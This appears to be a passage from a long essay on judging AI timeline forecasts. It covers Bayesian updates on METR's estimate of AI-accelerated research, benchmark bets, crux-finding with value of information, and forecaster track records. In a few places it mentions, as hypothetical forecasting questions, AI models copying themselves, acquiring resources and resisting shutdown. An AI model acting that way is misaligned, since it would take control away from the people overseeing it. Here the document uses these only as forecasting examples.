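Adding a second condition, a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, moved the predicted date later. A rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is very fast, but most of the trajectories that passed the first filter were rising even faster. For example, 40 out of 1,000 simulations might match the November figure of 1.7. In 25 of them, the speed-up is still only 1.1 in May and then rises steeply, with arrival in early 2027. In the other 15, it is 1.2 in May and rises less steeply, with arrival later in the year. The first filter keeps all 40, so the median arrival date falls in the steep group. The second filter removes that group. Estimating how steep the curve is takes at least two measurements at different times.

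The authors compared the filtered model with simpler extrapolations.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Model filtered on 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in research uplift per point of benchmark score | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures for how much of its research it has automated | Late 2027 |
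| Exponential growth in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

These methods don't provide five independent pieces of evidence, because they rely heavily on data about one company. Still, most of them gave 2027, and all the authors now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive that year unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down.

In August, Kokotajlo had given that milestone a 50% chance before 2029, so his median moved by about a year or more. Lifland's moved further, since he hadn't expected even the Automated Coder, a lower bar, until January 2030. Earlier in 2026 Kokotajlo had given about a 10% chance of AI as good as top experts by about 2027, and the low end of the group's new range for the end of that year was 35%. Going from 10% to 35% multiplies the odds by 4.8, although some of that shift probably came before November. By comparison, a whole presidential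 term without such AI could have counted against his earlier forecast by a factor of at most 1.4.

### What a 4% surprise is worth

If a forecast gave an event a 4% probability and the event happens, it counts against the forecast by a factor of 25 only relative to a rival forecast that gave the event a probability of 100%.

METR's estimate favours a forecaster who had given that result a 40% chance over Kokotajlo's August model by a factor of at least 10. But his co-authors' versions of the model had given it an even lower chance than his did. If one of them had said 1% where he said 4%, the estimate would favour his version by a factor of 4, even though it surprised them both. The same applies to most people with longer timelines than his. The surprise shows that Kokotajlo's forecast was poor, but it may still be the best forecast available.

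Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Mowshowitz wrote that the result was no surprise and that Greenblatt and METR's team should have expected it. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he added that many of November's revisions looked like people making up for an earlier failure to update. He may be right, but "no surprise" isn't a probability, and a rival would need a number from the same date as Greenblatt's to claim a better forecast. The date matters because Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 for the acceleration by October, which gave anyone forecasting then an advantage over someone forecasting in August.

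A surprise this large is also evidence against the model. Suppose that in August someone was 80% sure the model was roughly right, and gave the other 20% to alternatives under which a 1.7-fold speed-up had a 30% chance. The model gave that speed-up a 4% chance, so it contributes 0.8 × 4% = 3.2% to the total probability, and the alternatives contribute 0.2 × 30% = 6%. Once the speed-up happens, confidence in the model should fall from 80% to 3.2/9.2, or 35%. The filtered median of February 2027 holds only if the model is right, so it should now carry much less weight than it would have without the surprise.

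The authors partly made this point. They looked for reasons the model had failed, including wrong inputs and missing mechanisms, but called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no firm conclusion. They also admitted they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to overturn the main result. They didn't simply adopt the filtered median for their final forecasts, which seems wise.

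### The redacted evidence

The filter also treats 1.7 as known, but it is METR's estimate combined with METR's guess about causes. The two-step formula can allow for error here too. Take the 4% from Kokotajlo's model as the prior probability that the speed-up is at least 1.7. Suppose METR would report what it did 60% of the time if the speed-up was that large, and 10% of the time if it was smaller. The report then has a probability of 0.04 × 60% + 0.96 × 10% = 12%, of which 2.4 points come from the case where the speed-up is at least 1.7. The chance of a speed-up that large therefore rises from 4% to 2.4/12 = 20%. If METR would report the same thing only 2% of the time when the speed-up was smaller, the chance rises to 56%.

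Outsiders have trouble choosing between those error rates because they can't see most of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed the majority of what METR had found most informative. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, but accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

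METR was also cautious about the evidence it could see. Its index covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, so real abilities may have improved less than the index suggests. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani) also reports disagreement within METR's team. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR regarded this as very weak evidence. On the other hand, METR might have underestimated the acceleration if automation is still speeding up further automation.

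A large error is less likely because METR's researchers hadn't expected to find much acceleration, and because the benchmark figure of 1.9 doesn't depend on their guess about the causes. The 80% share does depend on that guess, and it is needed to treat a fast year as evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. METR thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025.

Some readers wanted more evidence before changing their minds. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic of rapid self-improvement who thought the report was "missing too much". Cotra, who now works at METR and was among those most alarmed by the findings, agreed that the debate urgently needed more and better concrete evidence.

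### A bet on benchmarks

Indicators can also mislead when people pick them carelessly. In 2022 the AI researchers Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu thought that many people's timelines were too short, and they offered a bet at even odds. They would win if no more than one of seven things happened before 2026, according to the terms on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*:

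- A model scores above 80% on every task in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects.
- A model scores above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator.
- A model scores above 80% on the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming test.
- An AI wins gold in the IMO Grand Challenge.
- A company trains one model with more than 10^30 FLOP, or with hardware that would cost $1 billion.
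- A robot reliably washes dishes and puts them away at close to human speed.
- Tesla's self-driving software makes less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

Well before the deadline, Barnett wrote on the market page that the pair would very likely lose unless something weird happened, such as researchers no longer publishing results on those benchmarks. In early 2025 the market gave them an 8% chance of winning. This forecast did not formally settle the bet, and the wording left some room for argument. For example, the Olympiad golds of July 2025 did not necessarily count, since the Grand Challenge has its own rules.

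They would lose if any two of the seven events happened. They could therefore lose because AI did well enough on a multiple-choice exam and a set of mathematics problems, even if no robot could put away the dishes and AI was far from transforming the economy.

Barnett gave two reasons for the expected loss. One was that his timelines had been too long. The other was that he hadn't thought carefully about the milestones, and that extrapolating past trends would have shown he should expect to lose unless progress slowed a lot. The second reason greatly weakens the bet as a test of timelines. Suppose someone with short timelines had given a 95% chance that at least two of the events would happen, and someone with long timelines who had checked the trends had given 85%. If at least two did happen, that would favour short timelines by a factor of only 1.12, or 0.16 bits. Compared with someone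 who had thought the bet was even, the factor is 1.9, but most of that is a penalty for not checking the trends.

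## Choosing in advance the questions that would settle most

Barnett expected to lose his bet partly because he hadn't thought carefully about the milestones. Two people who disagree about timelines can do that thinking first. They can look for a crux, a question that resolves early and whose answer would change their beliefs about a later, larger question. Before it resolves, they can also write down how much each possible answer would change those beliefs.

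An update stated in advance is more useful than one reported afterwards, when people can easily decide that the answer never had much to do with their main view. Someone who has written down how far they would move, as Christiano did before the Olympiad result, can no longer use that excuse. Others can also check whether the numbers are consistent while there is still time to fix them.

Without such a record, people often can't say whether they changed their minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports what scholars said after adversarial collaborations, in which researchers who disagree work on a study together. About 34% reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. Some of the complicated answers were reasonable. One scholar had learned when their own intuition held and when their collaborator's did, which a few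 probabilities wouldn't capture. Another replied that scientists' priors aren't relevant to science. A forecaster can't give that answer, because a forecaster's job is to give probabilities.

### Four numbers and a check

Call the larger question U and the crux C. Each person writes down four numbers:

- P(U), their present belief about the larger question
- P(C), the chance that the answer to the crux is yes
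- P(U | yes), what they would believe after a yes
- P(U | no), what they would believe after a no

As with Christiano's forecasts, the last two, weighted by how likely each answer is, have to average to the first:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U | yes) + (1 − P(C)) × P(U | no)

If they don't, the person already expects to move in a particular direction, and should move now.

People break this rule easily. Suppose someone puts 5% on transformative AI by 2030, gives a particular breakthrough a 20% chance by 2028, and says the breakthrough would raise their 5% to 40%. Those last two numbers imply a 0.2 × 40% = 8% chance of getting both the breakthrough and transformative AI by those dates, which is already more than 5%. At least one of the three numbers has to change.

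The same rule limits how often anyone can expect a big surprise. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues note that someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate above 1%.

P(U | yes) should include everything a yes would suggest about the world, not only what the event would cause. A forecaster might become more worried about AI if the US government passed strict AI laws, even if they thought the laws would help, because governments might pass such laws only after something alarming had happened.

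### Value of information

A question can have a large Bayes factor and still not be worth asking. Sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study said they would raise their probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI caused two disasters of increasing size by 2030. But they put the chance of this at only about 0.25%, so they expected to learn almost nothing by waiting for the answer. The study calls such an event a red flag. According to Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) in *CruxBench*, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, which most of the same researchers published in *Risk Analysis* in 2025, makes the general point that likelihood ratios don't account for how probable the crux is.

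The value of information, or VOI, takes account of both the size of an update and its probability. It starts from entropy, a measure of how uncertain someone is about a yes-or-no question:

H(p) = −p × log2(p) − (1 − p) × log2(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 bit at a probability of 50% and falls to 0 at 0% or 100%. VOI is the amount by which a person expects the crux to reduce it:

VOI = H(P(U)) − [P(C) × H(P(U | yes)) + (1 − P(C)) × H(P(U | no))]

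Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and finds a crux question with a 20% chance of being answered yes.

| | Chance of this answer | Belief in catastrophe | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | – | 25% | 0.811 bits |
| After a yes | 20% | 6.2% | 0.335 bits |
| After a no | 80% | 29.7% | 0.878 bits |

The beliefs pass the check, since 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%. The expected entropy afterwards is 0.2 × 0.335 + 0.8 × 0.878 = 0.769 bits, so the VOI is 0.811 − 0.769 = 0.042 bits. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all 0.811 bits, so resolving the crux is expected to provide about 5% of that information.

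A no moves this person closer to 50%, which leaves them slightly more uncertain than before, but it still gives them some information. VOI is also how much someone expects the answer to improve their log score on the larger question. By this measure, a yes is worth 0.178 bits and a no is worth 0.008, and most of the crux's value comes from the yes, which is the less likely answer.

Someone who is nearly certain has little left to learn. A sceptic at 1% might find a crux with a 20% chance of a yes. A yes would move them to 3.37%, and a no to 0.41%. The crux's VOI is 0.0075 bits, less than a fifth of the other person's, but still 9% of what an oracle could tell them. These two examples match the study's typical results. At least half of the worried group had a best question worth about 5% of an oracle or more, and at least half of the sceptics had one worth about 9% or more.

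### Value of discrimination

VOI concerns one person. Two people can both learn a lot from a crux and end up disagreeing more, so Rosenberg and colleagues also define value of discrimination (VOD).

They measure disagreement with log scores. Suppose Alice gives the larger question a probability a, and Bob gives it b. Add what Alice would gain by switching to Bob's number if Bob is right to what Bob would gain by switching to Alice's if Alice is right. For a yes-or-no question the sum simplifies to:

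disagreement = (a − b) × (log2(a / (1 − a)) − log2(b / (1 − b)))

VOD is the disagreement now minus the expected disagreement after the crux resolves. Alice and Bob may give the crux different probabilities, so the calculation uses the geometric mean of their odds as a compromise. A crux is convergent if its VOD is positive, meaning Alice and Bob should disagree less once they know the answer, and divergent if its VOD is negative.

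In one of the study's illustrations, Alice is 99% sure that AGI is coming and Bob gives it a 1% chance. Alice puts the chance of doom at 60% with or without AGI. Bob puts it at 60% with AGI and 0.4% without it, or about 1% overall. They currently disagree about doom by 4.26 bits. That disagreement would fall to zero if AGI arrived and rise to 5.09 bits if it didn't. The geometric mean of their odds on AGI, 99:1 and 1:99, is even odds, so the expected disagreement is 2.55 bits. The VOD is the expected reduction, 4.26 − 2.55 = 1.71 bits.

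VOD can't be positive if both people give the crux the same probability. Each person expects their belief after learning the answer to equal their current belief, on average. If they share a P(C), the expected gap between them therefore equals the current gap, or exceeds it if the answer could reverse which of them gives the higher probability. The same rule holds for the log measure. The search for a convergent crux should therefore start with near-term questions on which the two people give different odds.

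### Eight weeks of looking for cruxes

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, tried all this in April and May 2023. It was following up on its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters had failed to persuade each other about AI. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse with no recovery) by 2100, not when transformative AI would arrive.

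The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about AI, mostly on the recommendation of Open Philanthropy's staff. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant put in 31. Participants read background material, argued on a private forum and held one-to-one video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view.

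| Median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |

Much of even this small convergence came from outside events. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three cited how policymakers and the public responded to AI risk after GPT-4 came out. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, because by the end each side could list the other's best arguments much as the other side would have.

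The participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes. Participants made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour on each of four more careful versions. Among the questions resolving by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the concerned group, it was whether three of five named alignment researchers would halve their probability of catastrophe. For the sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster's probability would rise to at least 5%. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because such a shift would signal surprising new evidence. That seems right, but such a crux doesn't specify what the evidence would be.

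The best convergent crux was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The study illustrates this crux with two participants, under the aliases Blake and Yael.

| | Blake, sceptic | Yael, concerned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes | 15% | 31.5% | – |
| Catastrophe, now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
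| Catastrophe, after a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Catastrophe, after a no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The geometric mean of their odds puts the chance of a yes at 22%. On the log measure, the crux should remove 5.35% of their disagreement, which Rosenberg and colleagues convert to 1.2 of the 22.7 points. Averaging the two gaps directly gives a reduction of about 1.0 point.

Blake would hardly move on either answer. A yes would push Blake and Yael further apart, while a no, which is more likely, would reassure Yael and bring them closer. They would converge on average only if a yes is less likely than Yael thinks. With Yael's 31.5% chance of a yes, the average gap afterwards is still 22.7 points, so Yael doesn't expect them to converge. With Blake's 15%, the average gap falls to 20.9 points.

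The question about the five alignment researchers was the most divergent. Riley, a concerned participant, would go from 30% to 15% if the researchers halved their estimates, and to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic, was at 0.0000001% and would stay there either way. Claire also thought the researchers very unlikely to change their minds, so the compromise probability of a yes is low, and the expected gap grows from 30 points to about 33. When a question depends on the opinions of one side's experts, the other side can ignore the result, and seven of the nine sceptics who answered this question said that neither answer would affect them.

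These rankings are uncertain because each group had only 11 people. When the researchers redrew the groups at random from the same participants, only a few questions consistently kept their ranks.

### What carries over to timelines

The same formulas apply to arrival dates, but the list of good and bad questions changes. The question of whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030 had no VOI for the median person in either group. Many participants saw no clear link between growth and catastrophe. Growth is much more relevant to forecasts of transformative AI.

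The difference is clearest in a longer-range question, whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. The median concerned participant gave this 43% and the median sceptic 2%. If it happened, ten of the 22 participants would become more worried about catastrophe, eight would become less worried, and four wouldn't change their level of concern. Such growth would show that very powerful AI existed, but also that people were controlling it well enough to profit from it. That control hardly matters to a timeline, so the same growth would come close to settling whether transformative AI had arrived.

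People also need to choose a larger question on which they disagree, because otherwise there is no point in searching for cruxes. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90% that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. The groups differed far more when the institute asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The sceptics' median answer was 2450, and the concerned group's was 2045.

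Timeline cruxes should be able to do better than 5%. The years from 2023 to 2030 are only a tenth of the period from 2023 to 2100, so most of what matters for a catastrophe forecast would still lie ahead when the cruxes resolved. If a forecast about 2035 is made at the end of 2026, a crux that resolves in 2030 covers almost half the period.

### Why one question rarely settles much

The Forecasting Research Institute argues that when people disagree a lot, probably no single question would resolve much of it, because if one existed they would already disagree less. The arithmetic supports this. Suppose two people agree on what each answer to a crux would mean. The gap between their beliefs about the larger question is then:

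gap in P(U) = gap in P(C) × (P(U | yes) − P(U | no))

For a near-term question to fully explain a 39-point disagreement on the larger question, two people must be at least 39 points apart on the near-term one. Rosenberg and colleagues construct a near-perfect crux, in which Alice gives explosive economic growth by 2030 a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Few well-informed people disagree that much about the next few years, because they have the same recent evidence. In the institute's earlier tournament, experts and superforecasters often agreed about short-term AI progress but still disagreed about extinction.

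People may also picture different events when they imagine a question resolving yes. For "an AI resists shutdown", someone who expects dangerous AI will picture an AI fighting off a government, while a sceptic will picture a laboratory test that technically meets the criteria. Their honest estimates of P(U | yes) will then be conditional on different events.

The institute accepts that the study didn't find the best questions. It had hoped for stronger cruxes and invited readers to send in better ones. It also tried a more systematic method, which McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) describe in *Conditional Trees*. Experts built simplified networks of events, with probabilities linking each event to the next, and the researchers drew questions from these networks. Metaculus put the four most informative of the nearer-term questions to the public in its own *Conditional Trees* (2024),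 pairing each with the question of whether AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100.

Several cruxes together might change people's forecasts more than any single crux could. The 2023 participants never said what they would believe if three or four surprising things all happened, so nobody knows how much their forecasts would change. Adding up the separate VOIs would give the wrong answer because the cruxes overlap. For example, if METR finds that AI can copy itself, AI is probably also writing and releasing other AI.

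*all forecasting is conditional forecasting* makes the deeper criticism that a list of conditional questions can miss disagreements between people who see the world differently. It suggests taking the other person's model, including how it divides up the problem, and filling in one's own probabilities. If the two people still get different answers, they know which step they disagree on. This seems a good way to find candidate cruxes, though they would still need the four numbers to judge each one.

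### Can AI find better cruxes?

Dai and colleagues test cruxes against actual changes in belief, whereas the 2023 study relied on what people said would change their minds. Their benchmark, CruxBench, uses 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, such as whether anyone would return the jewels stolen from the Louvre by the end of 2025. For each question, a language model reads up to ten news articles and proposes a crux that should resolve within a set window of at most 30 days. A second model later works out the answer to the crux and when it became known. The researchers then compare the market's average price in the 24 hours before that moment, p, with the average in the 24 hours after it, p′.

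They can't calculate the VOI of a single crux, because the market never shows what the price would have been after the other answer. Instead they score each price change by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = p′ × log2(p′ / p) + (1 − p′) × log2((1 − p′) / (1 − p))

The average of this over many cruxes equals the average VOI, as long as prices don't drift in a predictable direction. This is the form's averaging rule applied to a market, and Polymarket's prices fit it closely.

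| Source of the crux | Average VOI |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 bits |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.014 bits |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 bits |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, the lowest of eight models | 0.009 bits |
| A random moment in the window | 0.007 bits |
| The best moment, chosen in hindsight | 0.129 bits |

Only the top three models beat random timing by a statistically significant margin, and their margins were small. On a market at 50%, 0.016 bits corresponds to a price move of about 7 points and 0.007 bits to about 5. The scores had a correlation of 0.90 with a general index of model capability, so more capable models should find better cruxes, although eight models is a small sample. Other models also forecast the main questions more accurately when Dai and colleagues gave them the answers to Opus 4.6's cruxes.

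Wording mattered as much as the choice of subject. For the Louvre question, Opus 4.6's crux was whether police would identify or arrest a suspect. The arrests moved the market from about 24% to 43%, so that crux scored 0.135 bits. DeepSeek-V3.1's crux was whether police would arrest and charge a suspect. The charges came four days later, after traders had already reacted, and that crux scored 0.002 bits.

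Individual scores are noisy because other news can move a price on the same day. Almost two thirds of the cruxes resolved to no because nothing had happened by the deadline, and prices rarely jump when a deadline passes. Dai and colleagues also tested the models on past events, so they had to leave out newer models whose training data might have included the outcomes.

Asking a model what its own forecast depends on doesn't work well either. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) had models name their cruxes in advance, then generated many separate forecasts and looked for the factual questions on which those forecasts differed. The two lists overlapped less than they would have after randomly shuffling the cruxes between them. Before one basketball game, a model named free throws as a crux, but its forecasts differed over facts such as how many turnovers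 one team had forced in an earlier game. People may be better at this than models, but two people who disagree would still do well to write out their reasoning separately and compare it before they choose a crux.

### A form for two people who disagree about timelines

Suppose A puts 50% on transformative AI by the end of 2035 and B puts 15%. They consider two cruxes.

- **Growth:** in some year up to 2030, US real GDP is at least 6% above its highest level in any earlier year. Official figures published by June 2031 decide it. Comparing with the earlier peak stops a rebound from a recession from counting, a safeguard that Rosenberg and colleagues built into their own growth question.
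- **Research:** by the end of 2028, METR estimates that progress at some AI company is at least four times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

B doesn't expect faster AI research to lead quickly to transformative AI. The numbers below are invented.

| | Growth: A | Growth: B | Research: A | Research: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(crux) | 20% | 4% | 50% | 50% |
| P(transformative AI by 2035, if yes) | 90% | 75% | 70% | 18% |
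| P(transformative AI by 2035, if no) | 40% | 12.5% | 30% | 12% |
| Check: weighted average | 50% | 15% | 50% | 15% |
| VOI | 0.13 bits | 0.06 bits | 0.12 bits | 0.005 bits |

The growth question is clearly the better one for A and B. Their disagreement is now 0.88 bits and the VOD is 0.30, so they expect the answer to resolve about a third of it. In percentage points, the expected gap falls from 35 to 26. A and B roughly agree on what fast growth would mean but differ by a factor of five on how likely it is. Real cruxes seldom combine these features, so they will seldom do this well.

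The research question is almost as informative for A, but B learns very little from it. The gap would widen to 52 points after a yes and narrow to 18 after a no, which averages to the same 35. The VOD is negative, at −0.16 bits, because the log measure counts the wider gap more heavily. A should follow this question closely, but A and B shouldn't expect the answer to reduce their disagreement.

They can also use the form to see whom each answer would favour. A yes on growth favours A by a factor of 0.20/0.04 = 5, and a no favours B by a factor of 0.96/0.80 = 1.2. The answer to the research question will favour neither, because both said 50%.

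Before signing, each should work out the Bayes factor that their update implies. B's move from 15% to 75% multiplies the odds by 17, so B is claiming that fast growth by 2030 is 17 times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2035 as if it doesn't. A's move from 50% to 90% implies a factor of 9. If B decides that 9 is more accurate, B should move to 61% after a yes, instead of 75%, and to 13% after a no.

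If the answer to the growth question is no, A should move to 40% without also applying the missed-date formula. The figures for a no already account for the years that will have passed by 2030, most likely without transformative AI, so applying the formula would count those years twice.

An onlooker who will use the result to decide whom to trust should also fix the discount in advance. Suppose the onlooker sets λ, the chance that the stated numbers reflect the two worldviews, at 25%, and assigns fast growth a 12% probability under both views if they don't. The factor of 5 for A then shrinks to (0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 12%) / (0.25 × 4% + 0.75 × 12%) = 1.4.

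## Adding up many results: track records

A forecaster with dozens of resolved predictions should be easier to judge than one with a single Olympiad bet. The difference between two people's total log scores is the logarithm of the Bayes factor between them, but only if each forecast took the earlier results into account. The probability that a forecaster gave to a whole run of results is:

P(E1 and E2 and E3) = P(E1) × P(E2 given E1) × P(E3 given E1 and E2)

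If two people forecast one benchmark, see the result (E1), and only then forecast the next (E2), their forecasts are P(E1) and P(E2 given E1), and their log scores add correctly. If they make all their forecasts on the same day, their second forecast is P(E2), which may be very different from P(E2 given E1).

### Ten results that may be worth one

Suppose A gives each of ten benchmarks a 60% chance of reaching some score by the end of the year, B gives each 40%, and AI reaches all ten scores. Each result favours A by a factor of 1.5. If the ten are independent, the factors multiply to 1.5^10, or about 58 (5.9 bits), which is very strong evidence on Jeffreys' scale. But if one underlying trend decided all ten, A and B could predict the other nine from the first. Both would then give the other nine 100%, so those results add no evidence and the total factor stays at 1.5.

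Most real cases fall between these extremes. Suppose AI progress is either fast or slow, and each benchmark has a 90% chance of reaching its score if progress is fast and 10% if it is slow. A's forecast of 60% then implies a 62.5% chance of fast progress, and B's forecast of 40% implies a 37.5% chance. After the first success, A's forecast for the second benchmark rises to 85% and B's to 77.5%. A second success therefore favours A by a factor of only 1.1.

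| Chance of success if progress is fast / slow | Factor for A after 1 success | After 2 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent questions | 1.5 | 2.25 | 58 |
| 70% / 30% | 1.5 | 2.05 | 3.0 |
| 90% / 10% | 1.5 | 1.65 | 1.67 |
| 100% / 0% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

When there is a shared trend, the factor can't exceed the ratio of the probabilities that A and B gave to the trend. In the 90%/10% row that ratio is 62.5/37.5 = 1.67, and ten more benchmarks of the same kind would add almost nothing to the factor.

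Gains on different AI benchmarks share causes. OpenAI's o3 model alone raised the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, from 55% to 71.7%, and the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to 24%. Epoch AI suggests that scores on different benchmarks may rise together because the benchmarks all measure the same underlying capability.

### Four results from the 2022 tournament

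As a real example, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and experts on 172 questions in 2022, and 38 of the questions have now resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities each group gave to four AI results that came true.

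| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Factor for the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Multiplying the four factors gives 65, or 6 bits. But the participants made all these forecasts by the end of October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, and all of them depended on how quickly language models would improve. Suppose that anyone who could imagine an Olympiad gold by 2025 also expected the three benchmark results. The chance of all four is then just the chance of the gold, and the factor is 8.6/2.3 = 3.7, or 1.9 bits. Nobody asked the participants how likely the four results were together, so we can't say exactly where the right factor lies between 3.7 and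 65, but it is probably much closer to 3.7.

Both groups did badly, but a ratio between them doesn't show this. Christiano's 8% for the same gold medal scored one bit worse than Yudkowsky's forecast, but it would have scored 1.8 bits better than the superforecasters' forecast.

Experts were more accurate than superforecasters on AI, but across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. On climate technology, experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Plants for capturing carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Perhaps experts tend to expect fast progress in their own fields,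 which would help explain why they did better on AI but worse on climate technology.

Individual forecasters also didn't beat two very simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of all forecasts did much better than the typical individual, but it still didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

### Weighting several forecasters

Bayes' rule works the same way with more than two forecasters. You give each forecaster a starting weight, multiply it by the probability they gave to what happened, and rescale the weights to add up to 100%. The combined forecast for the next question is the weighted average of their forecasts. This is the "mixture of experts" algorithm that Christiano defended.

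The algorithm guarantees that the combined forecast assigns the whole run of results at least the best forecaster's probability times that forecaster's starting weight. If four forecasters start at 25% each, the combined forecast can therefore never fall more than two bits behind the best of them, however many questions resolve.

A forecaster can end up with most of the weight and still be bad. The weights have to add up to 100%, so when everyone is wrong, the algorithm shifts weight to whoever was least wrong. If an onlooker starts with equal weights on the tournament's two groups and treats the four AI results as independent, the experts end up with 98.5%, even though they had given those results an average probability of only 25%. Somebody who had answered "50%" to all four questions would have given the four results together a probability 31 times as high as the experts did.

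In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director warned against assuming that the truth lies between the two groups, since both could be wrong in the same direction. The sample of forecasters also wasn't random. Three superforecasters had refused to take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks, and some of the most worried experts may have been too busy.

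One remedy is to reserve some weight for "none of these". This option needs its own forecasts so that it can gain or lose weight like any other forecaster. Here it starts with 10% of the weight, and its forecast is 50% for every question.

| | Starting weight | After the four results, if independent | After the four results, if a gold implied the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 45% | 12.6% | 39.1% |
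| Superforecasters | 45% | 0.2% | 10.4% |
| None of these | 10% | 87.2% | 50.5% |

Even on the cautious assumption in the last column, the reserve gets half the weight. This suggests that the panel lacks a good forecaster of AI progress, though it doesn't show what a good one would believe. The reserve's flat 50% forecasts also look better here than they should, because all four events happened. They would have scored very badly on the tournament's many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen. The onlooker should choose the reserve's forecasts before seeing any results, and a wide spread around the current trend would usually be more sensible than a flat 50%.

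Forecasters at the AI Futures Project did something similar in August 2026. They combined three methods of predicting the Automated Coder, then adjusted the answer for errors they couldn't identify. For Brendan Halstead, the combined model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. He would have got about the same numbers by giving 11% to 14% of the weight to views on which no Automated Coder arrives by those dates.

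Kokotajlo became slightly more confident instead, because the three methods had given such similar dates. But all three used the same underlying model of how AI capabilities grow and differed mainly in how they located the Automated Coder on it, so their agreement didn't rule out an error in that model. Lifland and Halstead did allow for unknown errors, but both moved their dates later, and METR's estimate in November then pointed to earlier ones. A reserve for unknown errors should allow for dates that are too late as well as too early.

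Weights can also become out of date, because forecasters learn. A simple fix is to take a tenth of each group's weight after each round and share it equally among all the groups. With two groups, neither's weight can fall below 5%, and a group that improves can recover within a few rounds.

### How recent AI forecasts have fared

There were signs before the tournament that superforecasters had trouble with AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reviews a contest on forecasting AI benchmarks that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters from the company Hypermind underestimated progress the most. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt were the best calibrated, meaning their probabilities most closely matched how often things happened. By the second year, machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters'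 forecasts were still too low.

Todd found much the same order in the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, and AI experts were closer. The table gives some of the forecasts behind that result, including Todd's own.

| Quantity | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
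| LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
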